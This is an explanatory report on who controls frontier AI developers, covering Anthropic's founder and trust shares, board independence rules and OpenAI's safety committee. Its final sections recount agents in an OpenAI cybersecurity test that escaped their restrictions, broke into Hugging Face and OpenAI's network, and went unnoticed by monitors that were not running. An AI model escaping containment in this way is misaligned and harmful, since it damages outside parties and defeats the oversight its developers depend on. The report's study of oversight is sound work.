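Anthropic added the founders' Class F share after the first draft of its prospectus, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared the seven drafts. The trust already chose most directors in the first draft, so the addition mainly took power from ordinary shareholders, who would otherwise have decided the remaining seats.

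The seven founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and other rights to shares. That is roughly a tenth of the company, if the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund make up about 5%, as Lichtenberg reports. The Class F share gives the founders a majority of the vote, and would do so even if they gave away nearly all of their stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of it.

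Founders of technology companies often have similar arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is less personal than most because no single founder controls the share. The seven founders have one vote each and decide by majority how to use it. Without a majority, the share's votes are divided in proportion to the public's Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the other shareholders.

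Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, hold two of the three board seats that shareholders elect. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

### Who could replace Anthropic's chief executive

Only the board can dismiss Dario Amodei, not the trust itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trust's four directors are a majority of the seven, so they could remove him on their own if they all agreed. If the three shareholder-elected directors backed him, a vote against removal or an abstention by any one of the four would keep him in his job, because three votes are not a majority.

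The number changes if the Amodeis don't take part in the vote. Under Delaware's default rule, a board decides by a majority of the directors present, provided enough attend. The table applies that rule and assumes the third shareholder-elected director wants to keep the chief executive.

| Who takes part | Votes needed to remove him | Defections among the trust's four that would save him |
|---|---|---|
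| All seven directors | 4 | 1 |
| Six, without Dario Amodei | 4 | 1 |
| Five, without either Amodei | 3 | 2 |

If that third director turned against him, the trust's four directors could lose one more vote in each case and still prevail. But the trust normally has a majority of only one, and a director it chose may come to like the chief executive or simply think he is right about a particular model.

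The trustees could respond to a defector by voting to remove that director and elect someone who agreed with them. If they decide by simple majority, three of the four current trustees would have to agree, so two could block the change. With all five seats filled, the change would still need three votes, but blocking it would also take three. The vacancy therefore makes it easier to protect a sitting director, and through that director the chief executive.

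The founders cannot replace the chief executive by themselves. Their share decides three board seats, so they would need at least one director from the trust's side to reach four votes. They could, however, remove him from the board. The Amodeis have two of the seven votes in Founder LLC, so this would take four of the other five founders. He would remain chief executive until the board dismissed him, but the founders could fill his seat with someone who would vote to do so.

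Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could have influence only if the founders deadlocked, and even then the founders would also cast their own Class A votes. The company's prospectus warns Class A investors that they generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

These calculations hold only if everyone accepts the result. OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove Altman in 2023, but a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors brought him back. At Anthropic, employees will also have some formal power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Anthropic's original design already let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Such a change would be hard to make because it needs substantial agreement from several groups. But employees whose fortunes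 depend on the company's success might rally to a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's did. The trust's power to replace Amodei is probably strongest if he has already lost the support of his staff.

### After the founders leave

Founders lose their membership of Founder LLC if they leave Anthropic, die or sell too many shares, and the others can remove a founder "for cause". The Class F share disappears once membership has stayed below three of the seven founders for 90 days. The share has no fixed expiry date, so the founders could control general shareholder votes for decades.

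The trust's share has no expiry date either. Once the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Staggering slows an outsider who buys up shares to take over the board, since only about a third of the seats come up for election in any year. It should slow the trust much less, provided the trust keeps its power to remove the directors it elects.

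Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission acquires the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a modest safeguard, because those provisions only require directors to balance that purpose against other interests, and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

### Anthropic's safety committee and the nominating exemption

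Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, so it has no majority when they disagree. The trust appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board in April 2026. Liddell worked in the White House during Trump's first term.

The trustees do not supervise the committee's daily work. They have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy under the prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They choose the directors and can then only advise or replace them.

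Another committee handles nominations and corporate governance. Companies listed on Nasdaq, as Anthropic is, normally leave director nominations to independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, KSL reported. Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors.

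Amodei's seat on Anthropic's nominating committee probably has little effect on who fills the trust's four board seats, because the trust can elect whomever it likes. Her brother and the other founders can fill the other three through the Class F share. She may have more influence over the safety and risk committee, because at many companies the nominating committee also recommends which directors sit on which committees. If Anthropic's does, the company's president helps to decide who reviews management's safety decisions. OpenAI's published rules for the SSC include no such arrangement, although Altman is a voting member of the board that appoints it.

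### The White House Accord and its dates

The six signatories of the White House Accord agreed to four layers of control over their most capable models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
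3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The Accord leaves each company to decide who sits on its committee and who appoints them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that, on legislation, the signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

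On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on a timetable with the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls. According to CNA, they will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date.

The auditor therefore arrives up to a month before the committee has to meet. If a company has no suitable committee yet, management will presumably choose the auditor who will assess management's controls. American law has prevented this in financial auditing since 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. The signatories could do the same by having their committees meet first, or by letting the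 committees confirm or replace the auditors in January.

### Who controls the other four boards

The Accord's committee will consist of directors, so whoever elects the board decides who can serve on the committee. The committees listed here for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia are those they had in 2025.

| Company | Who can elect most directors | Existing committee nearest to the Accord's |
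|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's directors | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and risk committee |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half of the votes | Audit and compliance committee |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes | Audit and risk oversight committee; privacy committee |
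| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | Not clear |
| Nvidia | Shareholders at large, with one vote per share | Audit committee |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the easiest task because both already have a suitable committee. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the foundation's board, whereas the Accord refers to a committee of the company's directors, but it would be unreasonable to object to this because the foundation controls the company. The committees at Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have many other duties, and audit committee members are usually chosen for their accounting experience. These companies could add an AI specialist to the existing committee or set up a new one.

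Zuckerberg has more control over Meta than Anthropic's founders have over Anthropic. He alone can elect the whole board, and Meta has no trust that picks most of the directors. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would issue non-voting shares, which would let it issue more stock without diluting his control. A stockholder has challenged the plan in a Delaware court. The Legal 500 expects the challenge to fail because Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg the votes.

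SpaceX's 2026 share sale concentrated power with Musk, as The Straits Times reported. Nvidia is the exception among the four. Jensen Huang co-founded and runs it, but he owns only a few per cent of the shares, and they carry no extra votes. Large investment funds could in principle vote out directors who neglected safety, but they have little reason to while Nvidia's profits are growing so fast.

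Regulators can set appointment rules for a board committee at a company with a dominant founder, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its 2019 settlement with Facebook (now Meta) over the company's handling of users' personal data. The settlement required an independent privacy committee of the board, with members chosen by an independent nominating committee. Only a supermajority could dismiss them, so Zuckerberg could not do so on his own. He still dominated the election of the board from which the members came, but these rules went well beyond the Accord, which has no rules on appointment or dismissal.

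### Google's ethics council of 2019

Google's earlier attempt at outside oversight of AI failed because of its choice of members. On 26 March 2019 the company named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on difficult cases such as facial recognition. The members included academics in computer science, philosophy and behavioural economics, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. Google also chose Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

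More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, objecting to her statements about transgender people and her organisation's positions on immigration and climate change. Some critics also opposed the drone executive because of the military uses of AI. One of the academics, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. On 4 April Google told Vox that the council could not function as the company had wanted, so it was ending the council. The council had lasted nine days and never met. James wrote in the Washington Post that she had wanted to help but met hostility instead of discussion.

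Google reasonably wanted a range of political views on the council, since conservatives in Washington would have given little weight to a council that only Google's own employees liked. But it chose every member itself and published the names as a finished list. It had no open call for candidates and no stated criteria it could use to defend a controversial choice or admit a mistake. The council was purely advisory and had little to offer beyond its members' standing, and Google gave way as soon as that standing was disputed.

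The committee Google has promised under the Accord is less exposed to a revolt of this kind because its members will already be directors of Alphabet. Employees can petition against a director, but only shareholders can vote one out.

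## What makes a board member independent

OpenAI has promised California that most of its company's directors will be independent, and the companies behind the White House Accord have promised independent board committees. Whether a director is independent depends on whom they must be independent of and what they are deciding. For example, a professor who owns no shares in a developer may be well placed to judge whether its new model is safe to release, but not whether the developer should keep funding his laboratory.

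### Four ways to depend on the company

Financial ties are the easiest to find. A member may own shares in the developer, receive fees from it or run a firm that trades with it. How much these ties matter depends on the person. A $100,000 consulting contract could matter far more to a professor than to a billionaire.

Personal and business ties are harder to see because no register lists them. They include friendship, gratitude for past favours, shared investments and the hope of a job later.

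Members also depend on whoever can renew or end their appointment. A trustee with a one-year term has to think about the people who will vote on his reappointment, even if he owns no shares and has never met the chief executive.

The fourth tie is dependence on management for facts. A director who knows only what the executives tell her will tend to reach the conclusions they would like, however honest she is. Nearly every outside director has this problem to some degree. It isn't strictly a conflict of interest, because it gives a director no reason to favour anyone.

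### Impartiality, expertise and courage

Independence depends on a person's circumstances, which outsiders can at least partly check, while impartiality depends on how the person weighs evidence. Paul Christiano had already published an estimate of the risk of losing control of AI when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he was not neutral. But holding that opinion does not make him less independent, and a rule that excluded people with opinions about AI risk would leave mostly people who had never thought about it.

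Independence is also distinct from expertise and courage. Ties to a company make a director less likely to resist management, but they don't determine what any one director will do. Two of the directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 would have struggled to pass a strict test of independence. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and reported to Altman, and Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, whose chatbot service Poe used OpenAI's models. Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the removal within days.

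### The stock exchanges' tests

American stock exchanges have the most precise definitions of independence. The New York Stock Exchange's rules are in its Listed Company Manual (NYSE (2026)) and Nasdaq's are in Rule 5605. Both exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors.

| | New York Stock Exchange | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| General test | The board must find that the director has no material relationship with the company | The board must find no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement |
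| Employment by the company | None in the last three years | None in the last three years |
| Pay from the company, apart from directors' fees | At most $120,000 in any 12 months of the last three years | At most $120,000 in any 12 months of the last three years |
| Trade between the company and the director's own firm | At most $1 million a year or 2% of the director's firm's revenue, whichever is greater | At most $200,000 a year or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |
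| Owning shares | No bar | No bar |

The trading limits are generous when both firms are large. If the head of a bank with $20 billion of revenue joined the board of an AI developer with $50 billion, the New York rule would let the bank pay the developer up to $400 million a year before its chief executive lost his independence. Nasdaq's limit depends on the recipient's revenue, in this case the developer's, so it would be $2.5 billion. The board could still find the relationship material at a lower figure, but would not have to.

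Neither exchange treats shareholding as a problem. Under the New York rules, "the concern is independence from management", and even a large stake does not rule a director out. This makes sense for ordinary corporate governance, where shareholders worry that executives will waste their money and a director with a lot of stock has good reason to stop them. It makes much less sense for a safety overseer, because shareholders and executives may well agree when a committee must decide whether to delay a profitable model. Anthropic's trust takes the opposite approach and bars its trustees from having any financial stake.

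NYSE also doesn't count donations to tax-exempt organisations, such as universities and charities, towards the trading limit. A company must disclose large donations only if the director is an executive officer of the organisation. A developer could therefore give millions to a university without automatically disqualifying a professor there from being an independent director.

The exemption for controlled companies, which Anthropic has used for its nominating committee, also covers the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. The exchanges therefore require the least independence where one shareholder already has the most power. Meta qualifies because Mark Zuckerberg controls it. OpenAI should also qualify if it goes public and its foundation keeps the sole right to appoint directors, but it would still have to keep its promise to California.

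### How Delaware's courts treat friendship

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's judges have taken personal ties more seriously than the stock exchanges do. Judges usually consider directors' independence when shareholders want to sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether to sue, so the shareholders must first show that at least half of the directors could not make that decision impartially.

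The courts once wanted evidence of clear financial ties or something like a blood relationship, but they came to accept that social circles and repeated business contacts can together create a sense of obligation (*Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Independence of Directors*, 2019). *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Director Independence* (Micheletti and Welch, 2017) discusses one such ruling, *Sandys v. Pincus*, on the games company Zynga. One director and her husband co-owned an aeroplane with the founder, Mark Pincus, which the court took as a sign of close friendship. Two other directors were partners in a venture capital firm that shared several investments with him, and Zynga's own board had not classed them as independent.

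The case closest to AI safety is *Marchand v. Barnhill*. A shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries sued after the company's ice cream caused a deadly listeria outbreak, claiming that the directors had failed to oversee food safety (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). One director, W.J. Rankin, had worked at Blue Bell for decades, and the complaint alleged that he owed his whole career to the chief executive's father. The chief executive's family had also helped to raise a large donation to a local college, which named a building after Rankin.

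A lower court had thought Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted against the family's wishes on another matter. The Supreme Court disagreed. It inferred "very warm and thick personal ties of respect, loyalty, and affection", in the words quoted by Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A director may vote to split the posts of chairman and chief executive, against the wishes of the friend who holds both, and still be unable to sue him. (The court was deciding only whether the allegations were enough for the case to proceed. It did not find that Rankin had done anything wrong.)

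A business tie does not always compromise a director's independence. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a suit over Zuckerberg's abandoned plan to issue non-voting Facebook shares. The shareholder challenged the independence of Facebook directors including Reed Hastings, then the head of Netflix. Netflix bought advertising from Facebook, but the shareholder had not shown that these purchases were important to Netflix or that Netflix got special terms. The court found no good reason to doubt Hastings's independence on that ground, and the suit failed. An AI company could cite the case to defend the independence of a director who runs one of its customers.

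### The 2025 change to Delaware law

Delaware's legislature has since made independence easier to establish. According to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, the legislature acted after some controversial court decisions, and opponents called the bill unconstitutional. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026.

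The new rule applies to companies with shares on a national exchange. If the board has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, and the director isn't a party to the transaction, a court must presume that the director is disinterested. To overcome that presumption, a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction or a material relationship with someone who does.

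In June 2026 a Delaware judge applied the presumption for the first time, in *Ayers v. Foley*. She held that it also covers the preliminary question of whether shareholders can sue without the board's consent, according to *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (2026). She read "substantial" as a higher bar than the old requirement of particular facts, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

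In principle, friendship can still legally compromise a director's independence, since a material relationship can be of any kind that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. But when a board has certified a colleague as independent, under criteria that barely cover friendship, the court now starts from a strong presumption that the board was right. In the Zynga case, that presumption would have helped the co-owner of the aeroplane but not the two venture capitalists, whom the board had never certified. It would have made no difference to Rankin because Blue Bell was not listed.

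The statute explicitly provides that nomination or election by someone with an interest in a transaction is not, by itself, evidence that a director lacks independence. Delaware's judges had already taken roughly this view, with some reason, because somebody has to appoint every director. For a safety overseer, though, the most important thing to know may be who appointed them.

OpenAI's company would benefit from this presumption only after a stock market listing. The foundation has no shares to list, so the presumption would not cover its directors, including the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), in their foundation roles. In any case, these rules mainly determine which lawsuits shareholders can bring, and people harmed by a model are usually not shareholders.

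### OpenAI's own test of independence

The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI requires most directors of the commercial company to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". On its face, this standard is stricter than either exchange's rule, but the same clause lets the company's board decide whether a director meets it.

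Boards of listed companies also judge whether their own members are independent, but they apply fixed limits on pay and business dealings and must publish their conclusions. OpenAI's agreement contains no such limits. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose its standard and name the directors it considers independent.

The choice of standard makes a large difference. In September 2026 the group counted ten foundation directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. It said six of the nine had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

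- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Bret Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer through Poe.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and BNY, which OpenAI's own website profiles as customers.

Eight of the nine directors are independent if the test excludes only managers, but only three are if every tie on the list counts, in which case OpenAI has broken its agreement. The group called the company "potentially noncompliant" but accepted that it meets a narrow definition of independence. OpenAI has publicly described its directors other than Altman as independent. Nothing suggests that any of these directors has voted to protect their own firm, and some of the ties are probably small relative to the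 director's wealth. But outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see the independence standard or the amounts.

The clause also covers only the company's board. The agreement contains no general test of independence for members of the SSC, who make the safety decisions. Its only independence requirement for the committee is that the chair not sit on the company's board. D'Angelo joined the committee in 2024 while running a firm that buys OpenAI's models.

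A separate clause requires directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on the duties they owe to each, so that they serve the mission and not private interests. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It is a little odd for an officer of the supervised company to teach its supervisors about their loyalties, and training cannot remove a conflict of interest. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

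The conflict is limited because the company has the same mission as the foundation, and its directors may consider only that mission on safety and security questions. A director who follows the rules therefore has the same duty in both seats when voting to halt a dangerous release. The trouble comes before the vote, when someone has to decide whether a question is about safety. A plan to launch a month sooner, or to spend less on monitoring, could be treated as ordinary business, which would let the company's directors weigh profit. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it separates safety questions from business ones, as Not For Private Gain also points out.

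### Five hard cases

The table applies the four ties to five people whom a developer or a government might plausibly appoint.

| Member | Money | Personal and business ties | Control of the seat | Source of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a large customer | Gains from early or cheap access to models; may still pass the exchange tests | Deals with the developer's executives over contracts | The developer's board or its parent | Management, plus the customer's experience of released models |
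| Director of both the nonprofit and the company | Any pay or shares from the company | Regular work alongside the chief executive | The nonprofit's directors, who include this person | Mostly management |
| Trustee without shares, chosen in consultation with the company | None in the developer | Depends on who suggested the name | Fellow trustees, after hearing the company's view | Mostly management |
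| Safety researcher who advises the government's AI evaluators | Perhaps grants, or shares from an old job | Friends and former colleagues in both places | The appointing board; officials control the other role | Management, and the evaluators' results if confidentiality permits |
| Chief executive of a rival developer | Large, and opposed to this developer | Often former colleagues | Whoever made the appointment | The rival's own research; management has good reason to withhold secrets |

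The head of a large customer has an interest in almost every major release, so recusal would leave that person little to do on a safety committee. A seat on the full board is easier to defend, because experience running a large company is useful there and most decisions have nothing to do with the customer's contract.

The trustee's independence is strongest on money and much weaker on control over who holds the seat. If the company can quietly discourage a candidate, it does not need to influence a sitting trustee. Anthropic could address much of the suspicion this raises by publishing whether management has ever objected to a candidate and what happened next.

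The researcher's second role should do little harm if both sides know about it. The main danger is self-review, since he might help the government test a model and then, as an overseer, judge how the developer responded. Recusal works well here because the conflict concerns a particular evaluation, so he can sit out either the testing or the judging.

The chief executive of a rival company has no reason to favour the developer and so counts as independent of it, but is hardly impartial, since a delay to the developer's next model would help the rival's own. American antitrust law generally forbids the same person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies came into competition. On a government advisory board, rival executives can instead be biased in the developer's favour, because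 they share an interest in light regulation even though they would gladly slow each other down.

### What research on independent directors has found

Most studies cover ordinary companies and measure fraud, pay, dismissals or profit. The evidence on fraud is fairly encouraging. *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 American companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar ones that had not. Outside directors held about half of the board seats at the companies that had committed fraud and about 65% at the others. This doesn't prove that outsiders prevented fraud, because honest executives may be more willing to appoint them.

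The results on profit are weaker. *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance* (Wintoki, Linck and Netter, 2012) followed about 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003. It found no causal effect of board structure on current performance after allowing for the effect of past performance on who joins a board.

The usual definition of independence may overlook social ties between directors and chief executives. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, looked for ties such as a shared university or military service at very large American companies. By that definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but counting social ties reduced the share to 62%. The boards without such ties paid chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

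Who appoints a director also seems to matter. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, chief executives earned more and their jobs depended less on performance, even if the directors were formally independent. The measure uses timing as a stand-in for who chose the directors, which works badly at Anthropic because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began. Every outside director would count as co-opted, including those the trust elected.

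The best experimental evidence concerns auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, these effects can't all be attributed to the appointment rule. Still, the experiment bears directly on the Accord, under which each developer may choose the auditor of its own safety controls.

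### Whether strict independence keeps out the experts

Few people understand how frontier models behave, and many of those who do have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work with one. A strict independence rule might therefore produce a committee of distinguished people who cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one and who depend on management for what they know about the models.

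*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied companies that new American rules had forced to appoint more outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where this was difficult. A frontier AI developer looks much more like the second kind of company, because its methods are secret and it has unreleased models.

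The usual reply is that experts can advise without voting. OpenAI moved in this direction in 2024, when it took its own safety staff off the SSC but left the committee free to question them. But members still need to know enough to recognise when an adviser is wrong. If management chooses the adviser, the fourth kind of dependence also returns.

Listed companies have rules that address both difficulties. Under the NYSE rules, every member of an audit committee must be independent and financially literate, or become literate within a reasonable time, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. A compensation committee can hire its own advisers at the company's expense, after considering their ties to management. A safety committee could similarly have a budget to hire its own advisers and at least one independent member who has tested advanced models.

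The SSC already has two technical specialists, Zico Kolter and Christiano. A developer that wants to appoint a former employee can require him to sell his shares and wait three years, as the exchanges already do for employment. But three-year-old knowledge may be badly out of date in this field, so for a safety seat it would probably be wiser to insist on the sale and shorten the wait.

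## What a safety board can stop and what it is told

Even a fully independent board member, such as a professor with no shares in an AI developer and no friends among its executives, could not oversee the company if it could ignore her or if she first learned of its accidents from the news. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) formally has the power it needs. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best public evidence on whether bad news reaches the committee in time.

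### What OpenAI's committee can halt

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The SSC can then require further safeguards or halt the release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to Delaware News. Management therefore can't overcome an SSC objection just by showing that it followed the Preparedness Framework.

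The committee's authority also covers safety and security practices while a model is still in development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for models with High capability, the level below Critical, before deployment but not during development. The committee could therefore step in if staff tested a High model carelessly, even if the framework did not oblige anyone to.

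Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee could request that the company delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He said the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed authority it already had. The main change is that OpenAI has now promised two state officials that the committee will keep that authority.

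According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements provide for a contract that gives the committee an approval right over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders know these powers only in outline. The company might need the committee's consent before each major release, or the committee might only be able to object, in which case a release goes ahead unless a member learns of a problem and speaks up.

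### The duty to consider only the mission

On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI's commercial company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the cost to stockholders. Anthropic says its directors may weigh both mission and cost to stockholders.

Suppose that more tests would delay a model by two months and cost the developer $5 billion in sales. An Anthropic director could lawfully count the lost sales as a reason to skip the tests, but an OpenAI director could not do so directly. The OpenAI director could still argue that the company needs the money to pursue its mission, or that a less careful rival would use the two months to overtake it. Both arguments are about the mission, but a director who privately cared most about the share price could also make them.

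The duty most helps directors who want to wait, because stockholders would struggle to sue them for sacrificing profit when the directors had no right to consider profit. It is harder to enforce against directors who want to hurry, because a challenger would have to prove what those directors considered. Delaware's attorney general could try to bring such a case as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

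Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this duty because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. These incidents are weak evidence of a breach, because controls can fail even when directors consider only the mission. Board papers on why OpenAI resumed testing after an earlier problem would be more informative, but they aren't public.

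### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this too had delayed a model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

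The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. If a release has to wait for the committee's review, a question management can't yet answer will slow it down without any director having to accuse anyone of recklessness. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether they were safer afterwards. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

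### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain and from two accounts of that report: *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

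| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents going online when they are not allowed to, but does not grasp what this means |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the agents and decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
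| 8 July | The main attack begins; it peaks from 11 to 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that staff had seen models in testing reach the open internet about six weeks before the attack. They then had two clear chances to stop, on 27 June and before the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On-call engineers deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless, so the June decision may have looked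 reasonable at the time. The July restart is harder to excuse, because by then the company had seen models reach the internet, received an alert and had a server crash.

For 12 days from 8 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors that read models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Even perfectly candid managers could not have told the SSC about the attack while it was happening, though they could have told the committee about the earlier warnings.

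### What the committee is known to have heard

OpenAI has described the SSC's part only from the point at which the incident became public. In its first post on the attack and the updates that followed, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It also said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. On 28 July it added that it would take the completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson also cited the committee's oversight to Fortune (2026).

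None of this shows whether anyone told the committee about the May sighting, the June alert or the July crash. Not For Private Gain could not establish this, and OpenAI does not seem to have said since.

The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped here, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee could have used its authority over development to insist on stronger isolation before the tests resumed, but only if someone had told it about the first failures.

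A reporting rule could help if it didn't depend on a junior employee recognising how serious something is. For example, it could require the company to tell the committee within two days whenever a model gets past its restrictions, whether or not anyone thinks the incident is important. But part-time directors would soon have many trivial reports, and would need people to sort them.

The fullest account of how staff handled the three warnings is OpenAI's own. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to study the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reported. That week began after all three warnings. Both organisations thanked OpenAI for access to its staff and about 1,300 agent transcripts, and called this an excellent precedent.

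### Directors without staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors with other careers. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He said this despite having reason to distrust OpenAI, which had sent a subpoena to his home as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit.

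Ten months later he co-signed an assessment by the coalition Not For Private Gain, which found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition thought this left out the nonprofit's oversight role. But Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, which the foundation doesn't do.

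The agreements give the foundation access to the company's employees and operational support, so the committee has some help. The coalition acknowledges this but says that both the support agreement and the amount of support are secret. A borrowed employee is also in an awkward position, because he may have to tell the committee that his own manager made a mistake. Two or three technical staff whom the committee could hire and dismiss itself would probably help it more than another distinguished director.

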